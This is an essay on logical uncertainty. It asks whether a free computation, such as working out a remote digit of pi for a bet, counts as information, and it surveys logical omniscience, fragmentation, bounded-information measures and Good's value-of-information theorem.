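# Can the result of a computation count as information? Logical uncertainty and the value of free computation

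## The problem of betting on a digit nobody has computed

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth depends only on logic and mathematics. Examples include whether some very large number is prime and what the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is. Each question has one right answer, which doesn't depend on any measurement or coin toss. Anyone who knows the definition of pi has enough information to work out the digit, but nobody can say what it is until somebody computes it.

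The statistician Leonard J. Savage described the trouble this makes for probability theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would first have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the bet could pay. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

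Computing digits of pi can take a great deal of time and hardware. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) recounts that William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, spent nearly two and a half years computing pi by hand to 607 decimal places, which he published in 1853. At the end of 2025, the technology outlet StorageReview reached 314 trillion digits on a single server with 384 processor cores and about 2.5 petabytes of storage. The run took about 102 days according to *Can π generate itself?* (Razeto and Rossi, 2026), and nearly 110 according to *Pi-high computing achievement* (Guinness World Records, 2026). The quadrillionth digit is more than three times as far out. Nobody would do that much computation to settle a ten-dollar bet, and it would be odd to call someone irrational for declining to.

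### Credences, worlds and decisions

Philosophers now mostly use "credence" for what Savage called "personal probability", a reasoner's degree of confidence in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone about to roll a fair die has credence 1/6 that it will land on four.

We can picture credence as a total of 1 that the reasoner divides among possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and for the die only six matter, one for each face. The credence in a statement is the sum of the shares of the worlds where it is true. "The roll is even" is true in three of the six worlds, so with equal shares it gets 1/2.

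The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives the standard axioms behind this picture. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. Every tautology, a statement true by logic alone, has probability 1. If two statements are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilism is the view that rational credences must obey these axioms.

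A reasoner also needs a rule for changing credences. The conditional probability of B given A is the share of the A-worlds that are also B-worlds, or in symbols

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Let B be "the roll is high" (four, five or six) and A be "the roll is even". Two of the three even faces are high, so P(B | A) is 2/3. Conditionalisation is the rule that a reasoner who learns A and nothing more replaces their old credence in B with their old conditional credence in B given A. A gambler who glimpses just enough of the die to learn only that it landed even therefore raises their credence in "high" from 1/2 to 2/3. In terms of worlds, the gambler rules out those where the roll is odd and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they total 1.

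Credences matter for action through expected utility. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and for small sums dollars will do. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities in the different worlds, weighted by credence. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, illustrates this with a bread distributor whose sales depend on the weather:

| | Buy 700 loaves | Buy 800 loaves | Buy 900 loaves |
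|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

A distributor with credence 0.5 in rain expects $21.00 from 700 loaves, $21.50 from 800 and $21.75 from 900, and so buys 900. With credence 0.8 in rain, the figures are $21.00, $20.00 and $18.90, so 700 is the best order. Savage had shown that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms about preferences acts as if maximising expected utility in this way. A weather forecast is worth having because it can change how many loaves the distributor buys.

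### Why the axioms require logical omniscience

If T is a theorem of logic, it is true in every logically possible world. The worlds' shares of credence total 1, so the credence in T is 1. This holds however hard T is to prove, and whether or not anyone has proved it. A reasoner who obeys the axioms is therefore certain of every logical truth.

Likewise, if q follows from p, then every world where p is true is one where q is true, so q gets at least as much credence as p. The digits of pi follow from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic and a definition of pi, so a person who is certain of those must be certain of every digit. Let D be the statement that the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is 7. The person's credence in D must be 1 if D follows and 0 if its negation follows, so a credence of 0.1 breaks the axioms of probability either way. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for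 this requirement to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth and of every consequence of what one knows.

Under the formula above, learning a mathematical theorem T cannot change any credence. P(T) is 1, and "T and B" is true in exactly the worlds where B is, so P(B | T) = P(B) / 1 = P(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that evidence that already has probability 1 can neither support nor undermine a hypothesis.

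Applied literally, the requirement would make much sensible behaviour irrational. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, asks whether it was irrational, before there was a proof, to be less sure of Fermat's Last Theorem than of the axioms of arithmetic. Andrew Wiles's first public proof contained an error, so some doubt was reasonable even then. The requirement also means that logically equivalent statements must get equal credence. The Axiom of Choice, the Well-Ordering Theorem and Zorn's lemma are equivalent given the other usual axioms of set theory, so on this view it was never rational to trust one more than another, even before mathematicians had proved the equivalence.

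Even a simple formula raises the problem. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p. The student starts out unsure, becomes more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, and is certain at the end. This seems like good reasoning, yet the probability axioms allow only the final certainty.

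One reason to keep such axioms is that they fit many ordinary problems well. Pettigrew points out that when someone estimates a coin's bias from twenty tosses, the hypotheses and possible results are easy to list and the logical relations among them are plain, so omniscience about them is a modest requirement. The best-known general argument for the axioms is about betting. A person with credence p in a statement should be willing to pay anything less than p times $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if the statement is true. The Dutch book argument is that someone whose credences break the axioms will, by this standard, accept bets that together lose money in every possible world.

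Savage's bettor is exposed to this. Suppose she has credence 0.1 in D and 0.9 in its negation. If the digit is in fact 7, she will pay $8.50 for a ticket that pays $10 if it is anything else, and that ticket loses in every logically possible world. If the digit is not 7, she will pay 50 cents for a $10 ticket on 7, which is also a sure loss. The companion argument from accuracy is similar. If the digit is 7, a credence of 1 in D is closer to the truth than hers in every logically possible world, and if it is not 7, a credence of 0 is.

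Neither result seems to show that she is irrational. One of her two bets is certain to lose, but she has no way of telling which. Dogramaci makes a similar objection to the accuracy argument, that a provably accurate attitude need not be rational. Someone who believed Fermat's theorem without having seen a proof would be correct, but not rational. Both arguments also depend on counting only the logically possible worlds, and the philosopher Ian Hacking's solution to Savage's problem was to count others as well.

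Many Bayesians, as defenders of probabilism usually call themselves, reply that omniscience is an ideal which people only approximate. David Christensen, whose case Dogramaci examines, imagines a hiker named Kelly who is confident that anyone near a wild grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near one, but does not conclude that she is in danger. This is plainly a lapse, and Christensen argues that removing every lapse of this sort leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience. The argument has some force, because every consequence in first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") can be reached by a chain of steps as easy as Kelly's. Shanks's calculation also consisted of many easy steps. Samora worked out the first decimal place with the standard formula of Shanks's day, π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), and needed little beyond school long division.

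Dogramaci answers that no norm of rationality requires anyone to calculate faster or work through more proofs. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he holds that people must believe a consequence of what they know only if they have, or ought to have, an interest in it and it is either simple or one they recognise. Savage's bettor has an interest in the digit because she has money at stake, but she need not believe the right answer, since it is neither a simple consequence of what she knows nor one she recognises. This seems right, and even those who prefer the ideal have to grant that the ideal doesn't help her decide what to do with her money before the computation is done.

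### Three kinds of ignorance

Hacking took up Savage's problem in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, and distinguished three kinds of case.

In Savage's example, the person knows an algorithm, a mechanical procedure that is sure to give the answer, but running it takes a lot of work. Anyone with Shanks's formula and enough time can compute any digit of pi.

For other questions, nobody knows an algorithm. Mathematicians call a number normal in base 10 if every digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run, every pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on for longer blocks. Most suspect that pi is normal, but Razeto and Rossi noted in August 2026 that there was no known proof. Computing more digits cannot settle the question, because any finite stretch is compatible with either answer, so somebody has to find an argument.

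There are also families of questions that no algorithm can settle in every case. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. If a sentence is a logical truth, a search through all proofs will eventually find a proof of it. If it is not, the search may run forever, and there is no general way to know when to stop.

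This difference affects how hard it is to comply with the theory. Savage's bettor could comply by paying for the computation, however foolish that would be. When no algorithm can answer every question in the family, a bettor can't buy one at any price. The digit of pi is the easiest case to think about because it is clear what finishing the computation would mean.

### The digit ticket

A hypothetical ticket costs $2 and pays $10 if the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is 7. Nobody involved has computed the digit, and the buyer cares only about the money.

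The obvious credence for the buyer to have in a 7 is 0.1, since she has no reason to favour any of the ten digits over the others. Earlier evidence did not always support that figure. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan noticed that 7 was scarce in Shanks's 607 places. Samora gives the count as 44, where an even spread would put it near 61, so someone who went by that frequency would have had a credence of about 0.07. (Shanks's digits are wrong from the 528th place on, which nobody discovered until the 1940s.) The evidence today is much better. Razeto and Rossi split the 314 trillion digits into 628 chunks, counted how often each possible seven-digit block occurred in each, and found no sign of bias. Even a proof that pi is normal would not fix the credence for this one place, since normality concerns only long-run frequencies.

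Now suppose that someone offers to compute the digit for her, free of charge, before she decides.

The offered computation is worthless to a logically omniscient reasoner, because she is already certain of the digit. With or without the computation, she buys the ticket for a sure profit of $8 if the digit is 7, and keeps her $2 if it is not.

The buyer with credence 0.1 expects to get back $1 for her $2, so without the computation she turns the ticket down. With it, she could buy the ticket if the digit is 7 and turn it down otherwise. She seems to have one chance in ten of making $8 and no chance of losing anything, which makes the offer worth 80 cents to her.

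But this calculation applies a decision theory built on the axioms to a credence that those axioms forbid. It also treats ten results as possible when nine of them are as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. Anyone who thinks she gains from the offer therefore has to answer two questions. What does she learn when the computation finishes, if the digit already followed from what she knew? And is learning it always worthwhile when the computation is free?

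## What is learned when a computation finishes

Suppose the buyer of the digit ticket accepts the offer. She has a program she knows is correct and free time on a machine she trusts. Before the run, she would have turned the ticket down. The program finishes and displays a 7, and she buys the ticket. Philosophers and information theorists have given several accounts of what she learned from the run.

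An account can explain why she should want the computation only if it allows her a credence strictly between 0 and 1 before the run. If her credence in a 7 is c, she expects 8c dollars if she sees the digit before deciding, and the larger of 10c − 2 dollars and zero if she decides now. The difference is the value of the run to her. It is 80 cents when c is 0.1, reaches its maximum of $1.60 when c is 0.2, and is zero when c is 0 or 1.

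### Why the output looks empty

On the possible-worlds picture, learning something means ruling out the worlds where it is false. Jago (2006), in *Imagine the Possibilities*, points out that on this picture no consequence of what a person already knows can inform them. There is no possible world where the buyer's program is correct, the machine runs it faithfully and the result is 3, so reading 7 rules out no worlds.

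Some philosophers accept this. Luciano Floridi holds that tautologies are empty of information, which is plainly right for "it is raining or it is not". Jago replies with harder cases. A student in a logic exam has to say which sentences on the paper are tautologies. If a sentence is a tautology, that fact is itself a logical truth, so a list of the answers ought to be as empty as the remark about rain, yet the student would find it very useful. In model checking, engineers use a program to search the states that a design can reach for a forbidden one, such as two users in the same account at once. The result follows from the design, but when the search finds a flaw, the engineers redesign the system, and Jago takes this as evidence that they learned something. The buyer's case is of the same kind.

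Jago traces the conflict to a 1975 argument by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. If knowing something means that it is true in every world one cannot rule out, and all those worlds are logically possible, then people are logically omniscient, which they are not. Hintikka gave up the assumption that all the worlds are logically possible, which leads to the theory of impossible worlds. Several of the other accounts try to keep that assumption.

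### A fact like any other

Hacking thought that a theory of decision need not distinguish what people learn by reasoning from what they learn by observation. One of his examples was a soap film stretched across a wire frame, which settles into a surface whose area no small change can reduce. Someone who needs to know that area can often either do the mathematics or dip the frame in soapy water and measure. It would be strange if the value of the answer depended on the method. The same applies to a passenger looking for the quicker of two routes on the London Underground, who can reason from the map and timetable or try both.

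Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, describe a case in which Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds to noon, and Moriarty has left the answer on a note within reach. Watson would be sensible to look. Standard decision theory cannot recommend looking, because it treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so the small effort of looking would gain him nothing.

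This seems right for decisions. The buyer, too, gets her 7 by looking at a screen, and her profit is the same whether we call that an observation or the end of a proof. But treating logical and empirical facts alike doesn't settle what she was unsure of. To have credence 0.1 in a 7, she needs a list of possibilities that leaves the digit undecided, and the logically possible worlds don't provide one. Hacking's list contains whatever the person has not yet ruled out, and it allows a credence between 0 and 1.

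### A fact about words, or about what the machine prints

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker keeps the worlds logically possible and treats mathematical uncertainty as uncertainty about sentences. If a proposition is just the set of worlds where it is true, then all mathematical truths are the same proposition, which is true in every world, and nobody is ignorant of it. On Stalnaker's view, people can still fail to know which sentences express it. Soysal's *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience* gives the example of Ola, who seems not to know that 5,801 is prime. Strictly, she doesn't know that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary truth. That is a contingent fact, because the words could have meant something else.

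Schwarz gives an everyday parallel in *Logical omniscience*. Someone walking about in a T-shirt may say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he is unsure how the Fahrenheit scale works.

On this approach, the buyer of the digit ticket is unsure whether the sentence "the quadrillionth decimal digit of pi is 7" is true, or whether her program will print a 7. Both are contingent. For example, in some possible worlds this machine prints a 3. She can therefore have credence 0.1 that it will print a 7 without violating any axiom, and she can update by conditionalisation when she reads the screen. This would solve Savage's problem with almost no change to the standard theory.

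This doesn't work because she already knows the text of the program, what each instruction does, and that the machine follows instructions. In every possible world where all of that holds, the screen shows a 7. By the axioms, her credence in a 7 must be at least as high as her credence in those facts taken together. If she is 99.9% sure that all of them hold, she must be at least 99.9% sure of a 7 before the machine starts. Her remaining doubt is about hardware faults and misprints, and it has little to do with why she wants the computation.

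Soysal calls this the closure problem, and Stalnaker raised a version of it himself. A student can know that each axiom of a logical system expresses a necessary truth and that the rules lead only from necessary truths to necessary truths. These two facts imply that every theorem expresses a necessary truth, so on the possible-worlds picture the student would know this of every theorem.

Some philosophers also doubt that what we learn in mathematics is about words at all. Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, presses a variant of the logician Alonzo Church's objection from translation. Roughly, an English speaker and a German speaker who find out that the digit is 7 seem to have learned the same thing, though one has learned something about an English sentence and the other something about a German one. Schwarz gives the example of explaining to his ten-year-old daughter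 why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. She already knew every step, including what all the words meant. These objections can be answered, Soysal thinks, if mathematical inquiry consists in finding out what follows from axioms that fix the meanings of the terms, but the closure problem remains.

### Information already in store

Stalnaker answers the closure problem by proposing that a mind can keep its information in separate fragments. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with two people doing a crossword who need a six-letter English word ending in "mt". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one of them fills it in. The other is stuck, yet would immediately say yes if asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". The information is available to that person for answering the question but not for solving the puzzle.

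Their model replaces a person's single set of credences with a table. Each row pairs a condition the person might be in, such as working on the puzzle without "dreamt" in mind, with an ordinary coherent probability function. The person acts to maximise expected utility according to the row for their present condition. When thinking turns the person's attention to new sentences, the obvious logical facts about those sentences become available, and every row is conditionalised on them.

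Moriarty now has an associate offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The first part amounts to S and the last to W, while the middle part denies that both hold, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. Watson doesn't see this at first, and his credence in the sentence is not very low. Any credence above 0.05 would make the bet attractive. Before paying, he attends to "S" and "not W" and gets the information that "S and not W" is true exactly when both parts are. Next he sees that "(S and not W) or S" is true exactly when S is. After enough such steps his credence is 0, and he declines the bet.

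Elga and Rayo count thinking as one of Watson's options from the start, with an expected utility like any other. The buyer's computation needs this kind of value, and they can supply it because Watson's opening credence is between 0 and 1. That credence still comes from Stalnaker's idea about words. Watson's uncertainty is spread over possible worlds where "and" or "or" works differently, and fragmentation explains why he hasn't yet ruled those worlds out. He gives no credence to false pure mathematics in any row.

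Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* that this does not go far enough. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so within a fragment a person knows everything that follows from what they know there. If one fragment contains all the premises and rules of inference, it also contains the conclusion, however long the proof. To explain how someone can be ignorant of a theorem, a defender has to say that no single fragment contains all the premises and rules. Soysal finds this implausible for Ola, who might have all the axioms and rules written out in front of her while she looks for a proof.

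The model avoids the conclusion by giving the reasoner only some instances of the rules at a time. A row need only include how "and" works for the sentences being considered. Elga and Rayo show that a reasoner with the fully general rules for "and", "or" and "not" on every row would be omniscient about that part of logic. But the buyer seems to have general rules. She knows what an "add" instruction does to any two numbers, and the whole program may fit on one page on her desk. Splitting up this knowledge just to keep her credence at 0.1 looks ad hoc.

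Schwarz agrees that in cases like these people fail to access information they have, rather than lack it. He notes that people can often combine two or three facts and act on the result but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He thinks we still need a theory of how people retrieve information in the form they need, but he is not sure there is a simple one.

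Soysal's own, more definite proposal is that a person knows a mathematical truth if their information settles that the sentence is true and they have an algorithm that reliably outputs "true" for it within some limit on time and effort. Before the run, the buyer's only reliable method takes far too long, but afterwards she can answer from memory in a second. I think this describes the change well, but it doesn't give her odds for the ticket. Her information settles the digit both before and after the run, and lacking a fast algorithm is not the same as having a credence of 0.1.

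### Surface information and depth information

Hintikka had earlier tried to measure what a deduction adds. *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970) uses first-order logic, where the depth of a sentence is roughly the number of individuals it relates to one another at once. "Everybody has a parent" has depth two. For a fixed vocabulary and depth, one can list every complete description of what kinds of individuals exist. Some of these descriptions contain contradictions that a mechanical check can find. Others contain contradictions that appear only when someone rewrites the descriptions at a greater depth.

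Surface probability divides a total of 1 among all the descriptions that pass the mechanical check. When a deeper rewriting shows that one is contradictory, its share goes to others. Depth probability is the limit of this process, where every contradictory description has probability 0. Church and Turing's result rules out a general procedure for finding all the contradictions, so no one can compute depth probabilities in general. Deduction adds surface information but does not change depth information.

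On this account, the buyer can have a credence strictly between 0 and 1. The description "The axioms of arithmetic hold and the digit is 3" can keep a share of the total credence until the analysis goes deep enough to refute it. However, the construction doesn't guarantee that each digit's share is a tenth, because the shares depend on how the total is initially divided among the descriptions.

Marcello D'Agostino and Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that Hintikka's measure makes every valid inference uninformative in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Propositional logic has no quantifiers, so its inferences never require greater depth. But the number of rows in a formula's truth table doubles with each extra letter, and a formula with a hundred letters needs more rows than anyone could write.

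D'Agostino and Floridi proposed to measure a different kind of depth. Someone who knows "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r" can conclude r, but has to suppose p and then, separately, suppose q. They call such suppositions virtual information, because they go beyond what the reasoner has been given. An inference has depth zero if it needs no suppositions, depth one if it needs them but never one inside another, and so on. A reasoner limited to a fixed depth can carry out all the inferences at that depth in a manageable time, relative to the size of the problem, and can learn something from an inference that needs more depth.

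This works well for logic puzzles but badly for the digit ticket, because running a program needs no suppositions. At each step the machine computes the next values from those it already has. One could write the whole run in propositional logic, with a letter for each bit of memory at each moment, and the final 7 would follow at depth zero. The buyer would then count as having that result from the start. Her problem is the length of the calculation, which a measure of nested suppositions doesn't reflect. Written this way, the run also contains no quantifiers, so Hintikka's surface information doesn't increase either.

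### Information for an observer with limited time

Claude Shannon's theory of information measures the information in an outcome by how improbable it was. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so learning which of ten equally likely digits came up gives log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The average over all outcomes is the entropy. A digit of pi is not random, so in this theory it has probability 1 and carries no bits. Applying a deterministic function f to a random variable X cannot add information either, because the entropy of f(X) is never more than the entropy of X. A related theorem, the data processing inequality, is that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source.

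Cryptography shows what this leaves out. As *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) points out, an opponent's encrypted messages carry a great deal of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, although someone who can't break the code can do nothing with them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family V of predictors, meaning the methods that a given observer is able to use. In the notation that *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out, the usable information in X about Y is

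I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest that any can achieve after seeing X. If V contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's measure. If it doesn't, decrypting a message can increase the usable information in it.

A single fixed digit has no average, so we need a class of cases to apply this to the buyer. Suppose someone picks a remote position X in pi at random, Y is the digit there, and the ten digits are equally common in that range. For an observer with unlimited time, the position determines the digit, so X carries all 3.32 bits about Y. For an observer with no method fast enough to do better than guess, the best prediction is a probability of 0.1 for each digit, with or without the position, so X carries no usable information. Once a machine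 has computed the digit, she can read it off and has 3.32 usable bits. The machine applied a deterministic function to the position, so it added no information in Shannon's sense, but it put the information in a form she could use.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a stronger result of this sort. They fix a time limit T and look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data among those that run within it. The total has two parts, the length of the program and the average number of bits that it leaves unpredicted. Formally, the best program P* minimises

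|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The unpredicted part is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to that observer. The length of P* is the "epiplexity", which measures how much structure the observer can find in the data.

Their theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, deterministic programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist. Suppose a generator turns 256 random bits into a million. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, and an observer with unlimited time could try them all to find the one that produced the string. An efficient observer can't do that, and can predict the string hardly better than a million coin flips. Finzi and colleagues show that the generator raises the time-bounded entropy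 by nearly the whole difference between the lengths of the seed and the output. This happens only because the generator is easy to run and hard to reverse. They also show that a function can add very little time-bounded entropy if a short, fast program can undo it.

They also tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule about neighbours. They trained language models to take a random starting row of 64 cells and predict its state after 48 steps. The models soon predicted rule 15 almost perfectly, made no progress on rule 30, and improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training. All three rules are deterministic and equally short, but rule 30 produced only output that looked random, while rule 54 also produced structure that a model could learn.

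The buyer's 7 is more like the output of rule 30. It settles her bet but gives her almost no information about the next digit. The theorem doesn't apply to pi, though, because a short program can print the digits of pi in order reasonably quickly. A long run of digits from the beginning therefore has very little time-bounded entropy for an observer with enough time to run that program. The digits look random only under a tighter time limit, or when the observer has to produce one from a remote position without doing the computation needed to reach it.

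These measures yield a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and with my example's assumptions it is the expected 0.1. But that probability applies to a class of digits, not to this particular digit. If the class contains only the quadrillionth digit, the best predictor is the one that always answers "7", which takes almost no time to run, though the observer doesn't know it is the best. To get from the class to a credence about her own ticket, the buyer has to judge that the quadrillionth digit is typical of the class. That judgement is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theory of bounded information.

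### Probability that changes through thought alone

In work from the 1960s and 1970s, the statistician I. J. Good described probabilities that change because somebody has thought or calculated, with no new observation. He first called them "evolving" and later "dynamic". His main illustration was computer chess. The rules settle whether a position is a win for White with best play, so a logically omniscient player would give "White wins" a probability of 0 or 1. A real player or a program has to estimate that probability from a limited search, and the estimate changes as the search goes deeper, even though the position stays the same. Each estimate can be a sensible guide to the next move.

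The digit ticket is an extreme case because the probability of a 7 stays at 0.1 for nearly the whole run and then goes to 1. Good could count this as an ordinary change of dynamic probability without deciding whether what was learned was about numbers, words or access. Since the starting probability is strictly between 0 and 1, the computation can be worth paying for. Elga and Rayo cite Good among those who have considered further thought as an option alongside acting at once.

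Dynamic probabilities break the usual axioms, because two equivalent statements can have different probabilities until somebody notices that they are equivalent. The offer is also worth 80 cents only if the buyer expects to see a 7 on the screen with the same probability that she now gives to the digit being 7. If she gave probability 0.1 to the digit being 7 but only 0.02 to seeing it printed, she would value the run at 16 cents. The axioms rule out such a mismatch for an ordinary measurement by an instrument she trusts completely, but something else has to rule it out once probabilities can change through thought alone.

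## Why free information cannot lower expected utility, and on what conditions

The buyer's expected gain of 80 cents illustrates a general theorem. Under certain conditions, learning something for free before making a decision never lowers a person's expected utility. Philosophers usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who proved it in a three-page note in 1967. He was replying to A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, when each is correct relative to its own evidence.

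Others had proved versions of the theorem before Good. Frank Ramsey had one in two pages of unpublished notes, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage proved the theorem in 1954 (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

Good also counted looking up evidence that a person already has on file as an observation, and so as worth doing when it is free. The buyer's case goes further, because the digit isn't in her files and only follows from things she knows. Whether the theorem covers her case depends on the premises of the proof.

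### Good's proof

Suppose someone has to choose an act, and the outcome depends on which of several hypotheses is true. Let u(a, h) be the utility of act a if hypothesis h is true. Before choosing, they can learn for free which of several findings is true. The findings form a partition, meaning exactly one of them is true.

If they decide now, the best expected utility they can get is

Now = max_a Σ_h P(h) u(a, h),

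where Σ_h adds up over the hypotheses and max_a picks the act with the largest total.

If they look first and learn e, they conditionalise on e and choose the best act by their new credences. They don't know in advance which finding they will get, so the expected utility of looking first is an average over the findings:

Later = Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_h P(h | e) u(a, h).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(e) times P(h | e) is P(h and e). This gives

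Later = Σ_e max_a Σ_h P(h and e) u(a, h).

Since exactly one finding is true, P(h) is the sum of P(h and e) over all the findings, so

Now = max_a Σ_e Σ_h P(h and e) u(a, h).

The two formulas differ only in whether they add up over the findings before or after picking the best act. Suppose a table has a row for each act and a column for each finding, and each cell holds the sum Σ_h P(h and e) u(a, h). Now equals the largest row total, and Later equals the sum of the largest entries in the columns. No entry is larger than the largest entry in its column, so Later is at least as large as Now. They are equal only if one act is best whatever the finding.

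For the digit ticket, the hypotheses and the findings are the same, and nine of the ten digits have the same effect. The table is therefore small:

| | The digit is 7 | The digit is not 7 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.1 × $8 = $0.80 | 0.9 × −$2 = −$1.80 | −$1.00 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Best entry | $0.80 | $0 | $0.80 |

Without the computation, the buyer has to pick a single row, and the better row has an expected value of $0. The computation lets her pick the best entry in each column, which raises the expected value to $0.80. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to setting taxes. A government that wants to maximise total net income does at least as well choosing the best tax regime for each state as imposing the same regime on every state.

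The theorem also applies to less informative findings. Suppose the machine has only a light, which comes on if the digit is prime (2, 3, 5 or 7). If it comes on, her credence in a 7 rises to 0.25, the ticket is worth $2.50 to her, and she buys it. She gives this a probability of 0.4, so the light is worth 0.4 × $0.50, or 20 cents. A light that came on for odd digits would be worth nothing, because it could only raise her credence to 0.2, where she is indifferent between buying and not buying. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Hosiasson with the general result that a more detailed partition is worth at least as much as a less detailed one.

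The prime light can also leave her worse off. If the digit is 3, the light comes on and she buys a ticket that loses her $2. Pettigrew stresses that true evidence can mislead in this way, which is why the theorem isn't as obvious as it sounds. The theorem is about what she should expect before she looks, when she must weigh three ways of losing $2 against one way of making $8.

If looking isn't free, we can subtract its cost from the expected gain. The buyer should pay up to 80 cents for the full computation and up to 20 cents for the prime light. So Savage's worry about the cost of thinking has a simple answer here, provided that the buyer is entitled to the credences in the table.

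### What the proof takes for granted

The buyer must have credences, in advance, in every combination of hypothesis and finding, and these must add up properly. She must also learn the true finding whatever it is, not just the results that someone has chosen to show her. The probability axioms ensure that her credences add up, whether the finding comes from an ordinary experiment or a computation. But for a computation, the axioms also require her to be certain of the digit already, so Now and Later are equal and the theorem is useless.

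A model that departs from the usual axioms to keep all ten digits possible may no longer guarantee the step that replaces P(h) with a sum over findings. For example, a buyer might assign probability 0.1 to the digit being 7 but only 0.02 to seeing a 7 printed. The step then fails, because her sum is at most 0.02 when it should equal 0.1.

Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out several further assumptions. The buyer has to be sure that she will conditionalise on what she learns and then choose the best act, and many real reasoners can't be sure of this. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it's dry. Computing a digit of pi can't change the digit, but it can change the offer, for example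 if the seller withdraws the ticket while the machine is running.

The proof uses the same credences for the hypotheses whichever act the person is considering. Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory instead values an act by the credences the person would have on the supposition that they perform it. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem then fails. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that the player would also take a second box with a visible $1,000. She offers the player a free look inside the closed box. An evidential decision theorist refuses, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. The theorem holds in causal decision theory, which considers only what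 the act can bring about. The digit ticket doesn't raise this problem, since buying a ticket is no evidence about pi.

The person must also maximise expected utility. Pettigrew discusses an example from the economist Maurice Allais, in which many people prefer £1 million for certain to an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. If a numbered lottery ticket determines the prizes, someone with these preferences would sometimes rather not know which range their number falls in, even for free. Good's theorem therefore fails in decision theories that allow these preferences.

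### Changes of mind without a new certainty

Conditionalisation requires the reasoner to become certain of some statement. The buyer does so when she reads a 7 from a machine she trusts, but a lot of thinking doesn't end in certainty. A mathematician may spend an afternoon on a conjecture and end up more confident in it without being able to say exactly what she learned.

Jeffrey thought that rational changes of credence are often like this. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he says that if Bayesians are defined as people who conditionalise, he isn't one. He considers himself a Bayesian because he recommends the act with the highest expected utility. He also proposed a rule for cases where experience changes a person's credences in the members of a partition without making any of them certain. The person keeps their credences conditional on each member and adjusts their other credences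 to fit. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends Good's theorem to this rule.

Skyrms goes further and assumes nothing about how credences change. He means to include Good's dynamic probabilities, which change when a person only thinks. His argument depends on how the person's credences today relate to the credences they think they might have tomorrow. Let P(A) be today's credence in A and Q(A) tomorrow's, which today is an unknown quantity like tomorrow's temperature.

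Today's credence has the martingale property if it equals today's expectation of tomorrow's credence:

P(A) = E[Q(A)].

It satisfies reflection if, on the supposition that tomorrow's credence in A will be q, today's credence in A is q:

P(A | Q(A) = q) = q.

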